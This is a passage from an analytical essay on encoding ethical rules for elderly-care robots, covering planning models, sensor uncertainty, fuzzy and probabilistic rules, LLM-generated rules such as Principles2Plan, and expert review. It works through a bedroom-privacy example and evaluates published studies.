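A rule for a rehabilitation robot shows how the first claim can fail. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine rules for a robot that supports patients with diabetes. If a patient stops exercising after too few repetitions, the robot first encourages them to continue, and only then considers whether they have a physical problem and, if so, alerts a nurse. A robot that followed this rule perfectly would first urge a patient with chest pain to carry on. The team chose this order to avoid needless interruptions and says that the robot's other software should handle severe problems.

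Dennis and Fisher distinguish verification, which asks whether developers built the system correctly, from validation, which asks whether they built the right system. In one project, they checked a robot that ranks its possible tasks by Asimov's laws, and verified that it chose a task that broke the third law, which tells it to protect itself, only if every other task broke the first or second. They add that this did not validate the laws as a statement of the values of the people affected.

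### A missing predicate

If the domain file has no predicate for "undressed", nobody can write the bedroom rule in PDDL. The planner then returns plan A (enter, hand over) without warning, because the plan satisfies every constraint in the file.

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, distinguish this fault from two others. The person who sets the goal may not know that a predicate exists, or may misunderstand it, for example by assuming that "undressed" covers someone in underwear when it applies only to someone wearing nothing. They expect such faults to become more common as programs learn planning models from data, because people understand predicates better when they defined them themselves.

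A designer can sometimes work around a missing predicate. Requiring the robot to knock before every entry protects privacy without a predicate for clothing, but the robot then has to wait on every visit, even when the resident is dressed or has fallen. To add the predicate properly, the designer has to revise every action that can change whether someone is dressed, such as helping with a bath, and give the robot a way to find out the starting value. De Sanctis and colleagues' rule language limits conditions to predicates the system can evaluate and obligations to actions the robot can perform.

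Even careful designers cannot make a planner's model complete. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) say in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* that incomplete models are inevitable because precise modelling has practical limits.

### When the sensor is wrong

If a sensor reports that an undressed resident is dressed, the rule does not apply and the robot walks in. If the sensor reports that a dressed resident is undressed, the robot knocks unnecessarily, or, if it cannot knock, has no plan. The resident then goes without the tablet because of a rule that should not have applied.

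Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, study robots that set their predicates with a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. In one of their examples, a radio stands behind the robot's gripper, and the model reports that the robot is holding a book. A planner that trusts this report sends the robot to the bookshelf without the book. Their method keeps a probability for each predicate instead:

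1. The robot asks the vision-language model about each predicate and compares the probabilities of the answers "true" and "false". If the likeliest answer is "null", meaning that the image doesn't show enough, it uses 0.5.
2. From these it calculates the probability of each complete state, then collects the likeliest states until their total probability reaches a threshold θ.
3. A planner looks for a single plan that works from every state in the collection.

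Suppose the bedroom door is half open, and the robot assigns a probability of 0.15 to the resident being undressed and is certain of everything else. With θ = 0.8, the collection needs only the state in which the resident is dressed, which has probability 0.85, so the planner can return plan A. With θ = 0.9, the collection has to include both states. Entering at once breaks the rule if the resident is undressed, so the planner returns plan B (knock and wait, enter, hand over).

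If the door is closed, the answer should be "null", and any θ above 0.5 makes the robot knock.

Setting the threshold θ is a moral choice as well as a technical one, and a single θ covers every way a plan can fail. A home might accept a 10 per cent chance that a delivery fails but not a 10 per cent chance that the robot walks in on someone. Repeated pictures can also create false confidence. The method multiplies the odds from each picture, so two pictures that each give an 80 per cent chance of "dressed" produce odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. But if a dressing gown on a hook misled the model both times, the second picture added no evidence.

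The modeller must supply θ and a question for each predicate, though software can generate the questions from the PDDL description. In the worst case, the number of states to examine grows exponentially with the number of predicates. Ten independent predicates, each with a probability of 0.5, give 1,024 equally likely states, and with θ = 0.9 the planner must find a single plan that works from at least 922 of them.

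### Distress in degrees

Some conditions are hard to classify as true or false even when the robot has perfect information. The last exception to the curtain rule applies if the user is "highly distressed", but distress comes in degrees. A degree is different from a probability. Assadi and Inverardi point out that in winter someone is more likely to be wearing socks than a sundress, but only the sundress makes them fully dressed.

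Their fuzzy version of the rule gives each measurement a degree of membership, from 0 to 1, in the categories "low", "medium" and "high". The membership function has the shape of a trapezoid, which rises from x₁ to x₂, stays at 1 until x₃ and falls to 0 at x₄:

μ(x) = max(min((x − x₁)/(x₂ − x₁), 1, (x₄ − x)/(x₄ − x₃)), 0)

For the heart rate of a 40-year-old, their bands put the corners of "medium" at 60, 90, 153 and 180 beats per minute, and "high" rises from 0 at 153 to 1 at 180. At 162 beats per minute:

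- medium: min(102/30, 1, 18/27) = 0.67
- high: 9/27 = 0.33

The program then combines the categories into one score, counting medium distress as 0.5 and high distress as 0.8. If heart rate were the only measurement, the score would be

(0.67 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.8) / (0.67 + 0.33) = 0.60

For an undressed user, the robot opens the curtains only if the score is above 0.6. They stay closed at a heart rate of 162 beats per minute and open at 163, where the score is 0.61. With one measurement, the fuzzy rule is equivalent to the true-or-false predicate "heart rate above 162". The fuzzy rule's advantage is that it can combine several measurements without a separate cut-off for each, but the final decision still has a sharp boundary that someone has to choose.

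The bands also need checking. The range from 90 to 153 is a common exercise target for a 40-year-old, so someone lying in bed with a pulse of 150 would count as fully "medium".

The modeller must supply the bands, a level of distress for each of the 81 combinations of categories, and the final cut-off. This takes little computation, but each additional measurement with three categories triples the number of combinations. The planner receives only the final yes or no, so it can still be a classical planner. If a designer wanted the degree itself to affect the plan, they could use it to scale a penalty. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) lists the choice between probabilistic, fuzzy and other representations of ethical uncertainty as an open question.

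### Uncertain effects and rival theories

A robot that knocks and waits may still find the resident undressed, and the people who approve a robot may disagree about which moral theory it should follow. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems. It uses a multi-moral Markov decision process, in which each action has several possible results with known probabilities. The solution is a policy, which specifies an action for every state and time step up to a fixed limit. The modeller lists one or more moral theories, defines how to evaluate every possible step under each one, and either ranks the theories or leaves them tied.

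To choose a policy, they adapt the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's procedure of hypothetical retrospection. One imagines looking back from each possible outcome and asks whether the decision was right, given what was known at the time. Suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. The company would have reason to regret making the beauty product, because it gave up the chance to save lives. It would have no reason to regret choosing the research, even if the research failed, because the risk was worth taking.

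In the computer version, a policy's outcome is open to objection if, under some theory, another policy has a better possible outcome and had better prospects at the start. A policy's non-acceptability is the total probability of its outcomes that are open to objection. The program chooses the policy with the lowest non-acceptability.

In the test case, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and will get more in two hours. If he waits, he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each hour. He could instead steal insulin from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. One theory assigns each death a value of −10, and the other forbids stealing.

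| Policy | Outcome | Probability | Utility | Open to objection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Hal lives | 0.16 | 0 | No |
| Wait | Hal dies | 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 | −10 | Yes, stealing had better prospects |
| Steal | Both live | 0.60 | 0 | Yes, stealing is forbidden |
| Steal | Only Hal dies | 0.15 | −10 | Yes, stealing is forbidden |
| Steal | Only Carla dies | 0.15 | −10 | Yes, stealing is forbidden |
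| Steal | Both die | 0.10 | −20 | Yes, stealing is forbidden |

Stealing has an expected utility of −5, compared with −8.4 for waiting. But its non-acceptability is 1.0, compared with 0.84 for waiting, so the procedure favours waiting when the theories are ranked equally. Stealing breaks the ban in every outcome, so it would score 1.0 even if it were certain to save both lives. If the modeller ranks utility above the ban, the objection to stealing no longer counts and Hal should steal.

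The published formula also multiplies each probability by the number of objections. This would raise the score for stealing to 3, because the model includes three possible outcomes of waiting. Waiting still wins, but a modeller who split one of those outcomes in two would raise the score for stealing again.

Kolker and colleagues also tested a more detailed version with ten-minute steps, a risk of arrest and separate theories for Hal's and Carla's welfare. In that version, the program chose stealing even when the ban had equal rank. The two versions differ in probabilities and theories as well as detail, so a recommendation from this method can be no more reliable than the model used to produce it.

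For the care robot, someone would have to estimate how often residents sleep through a knock, and how likely each result of every other action is. The detailed insulin problem had 286 combinations of state and time, and the program solved it in 52 to 77 milliseconds, depending on the theories used. But the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If each action has three possible results, a 20-step policy could have 3²⁰ histories, about 3.5 billion. Kolker and colleagues recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

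### Effects nobody listed

Suppose the robot parks its trolley across the bathroom door before delivering the tablet. The domain file records that this blocks the door, but no rule forbids it. The method that Klassen and colleagues used for the oil-leaking truck can still lead the planner to avoid this plan. It penalises a plan for each goal that the plan prevents other people from reaching. A goal counts only if the person could have reached it from the starting state. Each goal has its own penalty, or weight, and the plan's score is the sum of the penalties.

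If the resident's goal of reaching the bathroom has a weight of 5 and a nurse's goal of reaching the linen cupboard has a weight of 1, then parking across the bathroom door scores 5, parking in front of the cupboard scores 1, and parking against an empty wall scores 0. To test both goals from the same state, the compiled problem includes a special action that copies every fact once the robot has reached its own goal. After the planner has tried the resident's goal, another special action restores the copied facts so that the planner can try the nurse's goal.

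In the compiled problem, the planner minimizes only the penalties. The robot's own actions add nothing to the total, so the planner would accept a very long detour to keep the linen cupboard accessible.

A stricter version tests whether people can still reach their goals in their usual way. This would suit a resident with dementia who knows only one route to the bathroom.

The modeller has to list the other people, what they can do, what they might want and how much each goal matters. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot might obstruct unlisted goals to preserve the listed ones. In their tests, avoiding side effects took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning. In one storage problem, adding irrelevant duplicates to triple the number of objects raised the total time from 17 to 102 seconds, while ordinary planning took 0.4 seconds in both cases.

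This method makes up for missing rules, but it still needs a model that lists the relevant effects. If the domain file does not record that the trolley blocks the door, the planner concludes that the resident can reach the bathroom and scores the plan 0. An explicit ban on blocking the door would fail for the same reason, as Klassen and colleagues note in their paper on learned models. The score also depends only on what people can do once the plan has finished. If the trolley blocks the bathroom for ten minutes and the robot then moves it, the score is 0, even if the resident urgently needed to get in during that time.

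### Between the plan and the robot

Even with a correct model and a good plan, things can go wrong when the robot carries the plan out. In the model, the action "hand over" always gives the resident the tablet, but a real gripper can drop it. The resident may also start undressing after the robot has checked but before it enters.

Azran and colleagues deal with this by checking again during the delivery. Before each action, their program tests whether the action is unsafe in the states it is planning for. After each action, it takes a new picture, updates its probabilities and replans if the current plan has become too unlikely to work. De Sanctis and colleagues instead run a separate program that monitors the robot and enforces the rules as it moves. The monitoring program added negligible delay in simulation and on a real robot. Staff can add or remove rules without rebuilding the rest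 of the system.

Such checks can respond to changes that no one could have known about when the planner made the plan. But if they rely on the sensor that wrongly reported the resident as dressed, they can repeat its mistake.

Someone also has to decide how often to update each fact. Calinescu and colleagues point out that consent may need renewing only every few days or weeks, while a robot senses and decides in fractions of a second. Whether a resident is dressed can change within a minute, so a reading taken before the robot knocks may be out of date by the time it opens the door.

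## Generating rules with a language model

People who write rules by hand have to redo part of the work whenever the robot, the building or the residents change. In *Generation of Ethical Rules Using Large Language Models* (2026), Zhong, Song and Pagnucco use a language model to draft the rules. A person names principles such as privacy and beneficence, the model proposes rules for a particular planning problem, and a classical planner accounts for them through its action costs. The researchers knew of no earlier work that automated rule-writing. Their prototype, Principles2Plan, adds a user interface to the same method.

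### From a principle to action costs

The user supplies the domain file, the problem file, a description of the starting state, any assumptions about the problem, and the principles that should guide the rules. The assumptions matter because planning files omit most of the facts that make a rule sensible. For example, the care robot's domain file records that knocking makes "undressed" false, but not that residents mind being seen undressed or that the corridor is busy before lunch.

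The language model first writes the rules in ordinary language, using a fixed structure. After the user corrects the rules and rates their ethical features, the model translates them into PDDL-Ethical so that they can be converted into action costs.

Principles2Plan includes example problems for three fields: autonomous vehicles, firefighting and rescue, and elderly care. The table traces an invented rule for the care robot through the process. For simplicity, the extra cost equals the significance level.

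| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| The user provides input | The planning files, the principle "privacy", and the assumption that residents do not want to be seen undressed |
| The language model writes a rule | "Entering a bedroom while the resident is undressed is an intrusion", with "intrusion" as a bad feature |
| The user rates the feature | Intrusion: 4 out of 5 |
| The language model and the converter produce PDDL | Entering costs 5 if the resident is undressed and 1 otherwise |

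One way to write these costs in ordinary PDDL is to split entering into two actions:

```
(:action enter-undressed
  :parameters (?r - resident)
  :precondition (and (robot-in hall) (undressed ?r))
  :effect (and (not (robot-in hall)) (robot-in bedroom)
               (increase (total-cost) 5)))

(:action enter-dressed
  :parameters (?r - resident)
  :precondition (and (robot-in hall) (not (undressed ?r)))
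  :effect (and (not (robot-in hall)) (robot-in bedroom)
               (increase (total-cost) 1)))
```

The total is 5 + 1 = 6 for walking in now and 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 for knocking first, so an optimal planner, which minimizes the total, chooses to knock first.

Suppose a translation error puts the `not` in the wrong precondition. Entering then costs 5 when the resident is dressed and 1 when undressed. Walking in costs 1 + 1 = 2 and knocking first costs 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so the robot walks in. The file is still valid PDDL, so the planner returns this plan without an error message.

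Good features, such as reassuring the resident, take more work to encode because action costs cannot be negative, so wishing someone good morning cannot lower a plan's total cost. A converter can instead add a cost to every plan that omits the greeting, as Keyder and Geffner's compilation does for soft goals. Because every rule becomes a cost, the planner can break even a rule that begins "The robot must never" if obeying it would require a long enough detour.

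### What the two scores measure

The group tested the method on nine scenarios in three domains. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model and released in January 2025. The generated rules had an average Sentence-BERT similarity of 0.82, and code generation succeeded in 82.2 per cent of cases "with minimal manual edits".

Zhong and colleagues' paper on the prototype cites a survey of the field, *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025), for both figures. The citation is probably a mistake, because both figures appear in the abstract of the rule-generation paper on the research group's web page, *Machine Ethics*.

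A success rate of 82.2 per cent could not come from one attempt at each of the nine scenarios, since seven successes would be 77.8 per cent and eight would be 88.9. It would fit 37 successes in 45 attempts, or five attempts at each scenario. If the group did run five, the test still covers only nine situations, and repeated attempts at the same one are likely to have similar results.

Sentence-BERT converts a sentence into a list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *u* and *v*:

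cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Cosine similarity can be a poor guide to whether a rule forbids something or requires it. If a simple program compares only word counts, deleting "not" from "The robot must not enter the bedroom while the resident is undressed" leaves 11 words in common and gives a cosine of √(17/18), or about 0.97. "Stay out of a person's room until they have dressed" means nearly the same as the original but scores 0 because it shares no words with it. Sentence-BERT is much better at recognising such a paraphrase. But the sentence without "not" can also score highly, because it has the same topic, place and condition as the original, even though it requires the robot to enter.

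An average can also hide a bad rule. If nine rules score 0.9 and a tenth scores 0.1, the average is 0.82.

The score presumably measures how closely the generated rules match reference rules for each scenario, so it would also depend on who wrote the references. One carer might write that the robot should knock, and another that it should ask a nurse to go in. Both rules protect the resident's privacy, but a generated rule to knock would closely match only the first, so a low score doesn't prove that a rule is bad either.

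The success rate for code doesn't establish that the rules are correct, because code with an error like the misplaced `not` can still run. The rate also appears to include code that someone had corrected slightly, so the language model's rate without help may be lower.

Neither figure measures whether the robot's plan is ethically better. To test that, people could decide in advance what the robot should do from several starting states, then check the planner's output. For the bedroom, they might agree that the robot should enter at once if the resident is dressed, knock if the resident is undressed, and enter at once if the resident has fallen. With the misplaced `not`, the planner would fail the second case. Dennis and Fisher's check of an aircraft's landing sites worked similarly. Zhong and colleagues call their results "not exceptional" but promising, and say the prototype may need more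 human intervention in its current form.

### Translating a constraint into planning code

The evidence about the language model's second task, translation, is better. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can handle a planning problem with an added one-sentence constraint. The constraints don't concern ethics, but the researchers judged the resulting plans rather than the wording of the code.

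The study used two simple domains: BlocksWorld, in which a robot arm rearranges blocks on a table, and CoinCollector, in which an agent walks through a house to find a coin. Annotators wrote 100 constraints for each domain, averaging about 16 words each. The table shows how four constraints affect one BlocksWorld problem. A red block is on a blue one, with a yellow block beside them, and the task is to put the blue block on the red one. Without a constraint, this takes four actions.

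| The constraint changes | Example | Resulting plan |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | All three blocks are on the table | Two actions: pick up blue, stack it on red |
| The goal | All three blocks should end up on the table | Two actions: lift red off blue, put it down |
| The permitted actions | Anyone who moves red must move yellow immediately afterwards | Six actions, because the arm also has to pick up yellow and put it down |
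| The permitted states | No stack may be more than one block high | None, because the goal requires a stack of two |

The constraint about the yellow block is the hardest of these to write in PDDL, since the planner has to keep track of whether the arm has just moved the red block. One solution is to add a predicate, "yellow due". Putting down the red block makes it true, picking up the yellow block makes it false, and every other action requires it to be false. The goal must also require it to be false, or the plan could end before the arm picks up the yellow block. A rule that the robot must close the bedroom door immediately after entering has the same form. Huang and colleagues point out that PDDL3's constraint syntax cannot by itself express constraints on actions, or constraints on states that need a new predicate.

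The language models either wrote a plan directly or wrote code that other software used to find one. The code was in ordinary PDDL, PDDL3, temporal logic or the input language of a general constraint solver. The validator VAL then checked each plan against a correct description of the problem.

Adding one sentence that stated a constraint often halved the share of correct plans. Performance fell by around 30 per cent even for Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model in the test. On problems with 50 blocks, constraints cut the performance of the better DeepSeek models by more than half. The researchers also tested a version in which nonsense words replaced every meaningful name. Language models that wrote code had performed well on this version without constraints, but their performance fell by two thirds or more when constraints were added.

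PDDL3 consistently gave worse results than ordinary PDDL, although Gerevini and Long designed it for constraints. The language models made more syntax errors in PDDL3, probably because they had seen less of it in training. This could be a problem for a system by Favier and colleagues (2025), which, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, uses a language model to break a user's constraints into parts and encode them in PDDL3. That system starts from constraints the user has stated, whereas the rule-generation pipeline has to derive the constraint from a principle.

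Huang and colleagues also gave the language models up to three attempts to correct their code using the software's error messages. The remaining errors were mainly errors of meaning, such as a missing predicate. The software could report syntax errors but could not detect when the code left out part of the constraint.

Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *VerifyLLM*, unintentionally provide a good example. Their system translates household tasks into temporal logic, uses a program to check the syntax, and asks the language model to try again if there is an error. For the task "Heat water, add tea, serve", they give this formula, where F means "eventually":

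F heat_water ∧ F add_tea ∧ F serve

The syntax is correct, but the formula requires only that each step happens at some point. A robot could serve an empty cup, add the tea and heat the water last. To fix the order, one has to nest the steps:

F (heat_water ∧ F (add_tea ∧ F serve))

VerifyLLM uses a language model, in addition to the formula, to look for steps in the wrong order. A classical planner constrained only by the formula would lack this check, so the same mistake in a formula for "knock, wait, enter" would let the robot knock on its way out.

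The benchmark is limited evidence about ethical rules. It can count a plan as correct when the code is wrong but the plan happens to satisfy the constraint. Huang and colleagues found no such cases in 20 samples and called the rate negligible, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 per cent. They also leave combined, negated and ambiguous constraints for future work, and ethical rules are often all three. The curtain rule, for example, has an exception to its exception, and people disagree about what "undressed" means.

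The models have also improved since then. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released after the models in this benchmark, solved more tasks than the best classical planner in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues. Researchers are changing the method too. *PDDLCoder* (2026), for instance, uses agents to generate PDDL. Current models would probably lose less than 30 per cent when someone adds a constraint. The exact figure matters a good deal to a care home, because the remaining errors are likely to produce no error message.

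### General rules for a particular place

A rule that someone generates before planning can refer only to what people knew at the time. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, instead generate specific rules while the robot is working. Their system, RoboGuard, checks plans that come from another language model. It works as follows:

1. Before the robot starts, a designer describes its actions and writes a few general rules. In the tests, these were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically, and to avoid potentially hazardous areas.
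2. As the robot moves, it builds a map of places and objects, including people. The map records which places are connected and from where the robot can reach each object.
3. A language model takes each general rule in turn, reasons step by step about how it applies to the current map, and writes temporal-logic formulas.
4. Conventional software joins the formulas with "and" and checks the proposed plan against them. If the plan breaks one, the software replaces it with a plan that satisfies them all.

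The language model that writes the formulas never receives the user's instructions, so a user cannot talk it out of a rule.

The formulas consist of statements that pair an action with a place or object on the map, such as "go to the bedroom". For the care robot, the general rule "respect privacy" might become "never go to the bedroom" or, if the robot can knock, "do not go to the bedroom until you have knocked". Neither formula includes the word "undressed", so the language model has to take the resident's clothing into account when it chooses the formula, and choose again when the resident has dressed. In the classical planner's model, "undressed" is a predicate, so the planner can itself determine that knocking would remove the obstacle.

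In tests that included users trying to make the robot cause harm, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans the robot carried out from over 92 per cent to below 3 per cent. The robot still completed all its harmless tasks, but these involved finding objects and inspecting safe areas, so they are weak evidence about whether RoboGuard would let a robot enter a bedroom when it has a good reason to.

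Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the formulas. The remaining failures therefore came from the formulas, for example when the language model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the failure rate from 12.8 to 4.3 per cent in one set of tests.

The formulas also depend on what is on the map. In one test, the researchers told the robot to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard generated no constraint at first because the map was empty, then generated one when the robot found somebody. This is soon enough to prevent a collision, but if the robot had to open a door to discover that a resident was undressed, the constraint would come too late to protect their privacy.

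### Assumptions that people leave unstated

An earlier project left the rule-writing to people and used a language model to fill in background knowledge. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, start from two SLEEC rules for a robot with a low battery:

```
when BatteryLow then MuteNotifications
when BatteryLow then SendUserWarning
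```

A warning is useless if the robot has just muted its notifications, but the checking tool LEGOS-SLEEC doesn't find this conflict because it treats the two responses as unrelated labels. When the researchers asked GPT-4 about the responses, it suggested that they contradict each other, and with this information the tool could detect the conflict.

The language model can suggest relations between events, for example that one includes another, that two cannot happen together, or that one has to happen before another. Software removes suggestions that are logically inconsistent, and the people who wrote the rules then remove any that are wrong for their setting.

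That last check is important because a false relation can mislead the tool. If the language model wrongly treats two actions as incompatible, the tool reports a conflict that does not exist, and the group wastes time on it. If the model wrongly treats calling a nurse as the same as calling the family, the tool may report that one of two rules is redundant, and the group may delete a rule it needs.

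People make mistakes of this kind too. The paper gives "closing the door happens before locking it" as an example, but its definition of "happens before" reverses the two events. Under that definition, the example means that nobody can close a door until someone has locked it.

The same technique could catch conflicts between draft rules in the rule-generation pipeline. A language model that writes 20 rules from two principles may well produce two that cannot both be followed, and neither Sentence-BERT nor a test of whether the code runs would detect the conflict.

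### Learning norms from what people do

A principle such as "respect people's personal space" does not include a distance. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) gets such numbers from recordings of people driving cars and steering robots. It treats every recording as acceptable behaviour and creates bad examples by altering the recordings, for instance so that a car speeds or follows too closely. A language model then proposes temporal-logic formulas, and a search favours those that the original recordings satisfy and the altered ones break.

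From recordings of robots on pavements, they obtained a constraint with 17 parts, all of which must hold at all times. One part requires a clearance of at least 0.48 metres. Another, where G means "always", is:

G (people in the crowd ≥ 3 ∨ clearance ≥ 0.6 m)

The robot has to stay at least 0.6 metres away unless there are three or more people around it. The "unless" clause is a defeater, though nobody wrote it. It presumably reflects how people steer a robot when a crowd leaves them less room.

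In a simulated driving test, collisions fell from 14 to 4 when a constraint learned from the driving data was used to veto a language-model driver's actions. But a constraint learned from recordings comes without a reason, so a reviewer cannot tell whether 0.48 metres reflects courtesy or the width of the pavement. It can also preserve bad habits: if the carers in a home usually walk in without knocking, a robot trained on recordings of their work would learn to do the same. EvoPlan guarantees only that the robot's planned route satisfies the learned constraint.

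Rules generated by a language model may use words that the domain file does not. The project also provides some 2026 evidence on this kind of mismatch. In one of its examples, the goal is for something to be "heated", but the relevant action is called "toast". With mismatches like this, the classical planner Fast Downward solved 44 per cent of household tasks and 0 per cent of block puzzles. EvoPlan, which uses a language model to match the words and propose plans, solved between 98 and 100 per cent. It used language models that an organisation can run on its own computers, such as Gemma 4 31B. When the words already matched, Fast Downward did at least as well as EvoPlan.

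A language model could match "naked" in a rule to "undressed" in the domain file. The match would be wrong if the home counts a resident in underwear as undressed, because the rule would then cover more people than its author intended.

### How well models handle beneficence

The pipeline also relies on the language model to identify what a principle such as beneficence requires. *PRINCIPLISMQA* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 3,648 questions about medical ethics, organised by Beauchamp and Childress's four principles. Of these, 2,182 are multiple-choice questions that test knowledge, and 1,466 are open questions about clinical dilemmas. A language model marks each open answer against a list of points reviewed by medical experts, giving half marks for partly covering a point.

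The table compares scores for beneficence, out of 100, with the range of scores for autonomy, nonmaleficence and justice.

| Model | Knowledge: beneficence | Knowledge: other principles | Dilemmas: beneficence | Dilemmas: other principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 66.6 | 73.6–80.0 | 82.4 | 78.8–82.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.2 | 78.5–79.8 | 71.8 | 68.6–72.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2 | 70.0–78.6 | 67.4 | 64.4–67.5 |

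Hong and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that language models struggle most with beneficence, especially in practice. Scores on the knowledge questions were much lower for beneficence than for the other principles. On the dilemmas, though, these three models did about as well on beneficence as on the others, and o3 did slightly better.

The dilemmas are closer to drafting rules because they require applying a principle to a case. That is mildly encouraging for the pipeline. But answers earn credit on the experts' lists for mentioning the right considerations, while a rule must specify what the robot should do about them. "Consider both the resident's health and their privacy" might earn full credit as part of an answer, but a planner couldn't act on it.

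Hong and colleagues also observe that most language models propose one course of action and defend it instead of comparing alternatives. For the undressed resident, a language model might draft a sensible rule about knocking without considering that a nurse could take the tablet in, or that the tablet could wait until after breakfast. Townsend and colleagues' procedure for handwritten rules addresses this by requiring the group to look for ways each draft could do harm. A user could ask a language model to check its own drafts in the same way.

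The newest models in the test are from 2025, so current models would probably score higher. Hong and colleagues have released their questions and test scripts, so anyone who wants to generate rules with a newer model can first test it on beneficence.

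## Review by a domain expert before planning

In Principles2Plan, a person checks the language model's draft before the planner uses it, because a rule can read well and run as code but still send the robot into the bedroom at the wrong moment. Zhong and colleagues designed the prototype for domain experts, such as someone who knows elderly care, and for researchers in AI ethics and robotics.

### The four pages of Principles2Plan

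On the input page, the expert supplies the planning files, assumptions and principles, and chooses a language model. Omissions here affect every later step. For example, if the expert doesn't mention that visitors use the corridor, the language model is unlikely to draft a rule against calling out the name of a medicine there.

The expert next uses the rule editor, which lists the draft rules in ordinary language, each with the language model's reason for it. The expert can add, remove and change rules. The reasons can help the expert spot a bad rule. For example, a rule that penalises every entry into a bedroom is broader than its reason if the reason is that residents do not want anyone to see them undressed. The expert then rates the significance of each ethical feature from 1 to 5.

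The code editor shows these rules next to the PDDL-Ethical code that the language model wrote from them. A conversion program later turns this code into ordinary PDDL. Because the expert reviews the code before that step, the review does not reveal a penalty that turns out too small.

On the last page, the expert sees two plans side by side. The planner made one with the ethical rules and the other from the original files.

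| Fault | Example | Page where it first shows | What the expert has to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | No rule about calling out a medicine's name | Rule editor | Something that is not on the list |
| Wrong condition | Entering is an intrusion "at night" | Rule editor | Residents also undress during the day |
| Over-broad ban | Every entry is an intrusion | Rule editor | The robot has to enter to deliver anything |
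| Mistranslation | A misplaced `not` | Code editor | The extra cost applies to the wrong kind of entry |
| Bad rating | Intrusion gets 2 out of 5 | Plans | The robot walks in despite the rule |

A missing rule is probably the hardest of these to catch, because nothing in the list of rules shows that it is missing. An expert who considered physical, informational, decisional and associational privacy in turn would be more likely to notice the gap than one who only read the list.

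### The case for review

The argument for relying on this review has four premises:

1. The expert understands each rule.
2. The expert can tell whether the code means the same as the rule.
3. The expert can foresee how the rules will change the robot's plans.
4. The expert has the standing to decide.

If all four premises are true, the expert's approval is a good reason to let the robot follow the rules. Zhong and colleagues did not test any of them. Their three-page demonstration paper, published in March 2026, reports no user study. The prototype also assumes that users understand basic planning and know PDDL and PDDL-Ethical, and they concede that the intended users are unlikely to have this knowledge. The best evidence on the first three premises therefore comes from experiments in which people checked other kinds of rules and code.

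### Understanding the rules

A carer needs no training to read "Entering a bedroom while the resident is undressed is an intrusion", and probably knows better than an engineer what it means in practice. There is also some evidence that people can work out a robot's principle from a short explanation. Krarup and colleagues (2022) analysed answers from 245 people. Each participant read a robot's verdict on the lever version of the trolley problem and a one- or two-sentence explanation based on one principle, then predicted the robot's verdict on the footbridge version.

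Both groups knew that the robot approved of pulling the lever, but they read different reasons for its verdict. People who read that "five saved lives is better than one saved life" thought the robot was more likely to approve of pushing the man than did people who read that pulling a lever "is not inherently bad". They must therefore have used the robot's reason as well as its verdict.

But every group received an explanation, so the study doesn't show how well people would have predicted without one. The participants who read about the lever also had to decide for themselves that pushing someone is inherently bad. In a planning model, whether an action is inherently bad depends on the value the modeller gave it, so people who fully understood the principle could still predict the wrong verdict.

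Interactions between rules are harder to understand. Suppose one rule requires a robot to call the emergency services within two minutes of a fall, and another forbids the call if the emergency level is low. A checking program can find the conflict, but reports it as a string of event names and clock ticks. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) presents SLEEC-LLM, which uses a language model to turn such a report into a plain-language scenario. The tool also names the two rules and suggests repairs.

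Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tried the tool. Each group had 25 minutes to repair a set of four rules with the tool, then 25 minutes to repair a different set without it. With the tool, both groups repaired all four rules, one of them in half the time. Without it, both had repaired only two when the time ran out. Tiredness may explain part of the difference, since both groups used the tool first. The measure of success was also narrow. A set counted as repaired once the checker found no conflict, so a group could succeed by deleting the rule that protects the resident.

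Showing reviewers less information also seems to help. An earlier version of LEGOS-SLEEC listed the value of every measurement at every moment. Kolyakov and colleagues watched people resolve conflicts with it and found that they used only 3 of 15 measurements in one project and 1 of 21 in another. The new version leaves out most of the unused measurements.

### Comparing the rules with the code

The care home's expert has to decide whether a sentence and some code mean the same thing. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) report an experiment on a similar task in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a description of what it should do and an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code stating a condition that the function's result must meet. The programmers had to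 decide whether each assertion was correct.

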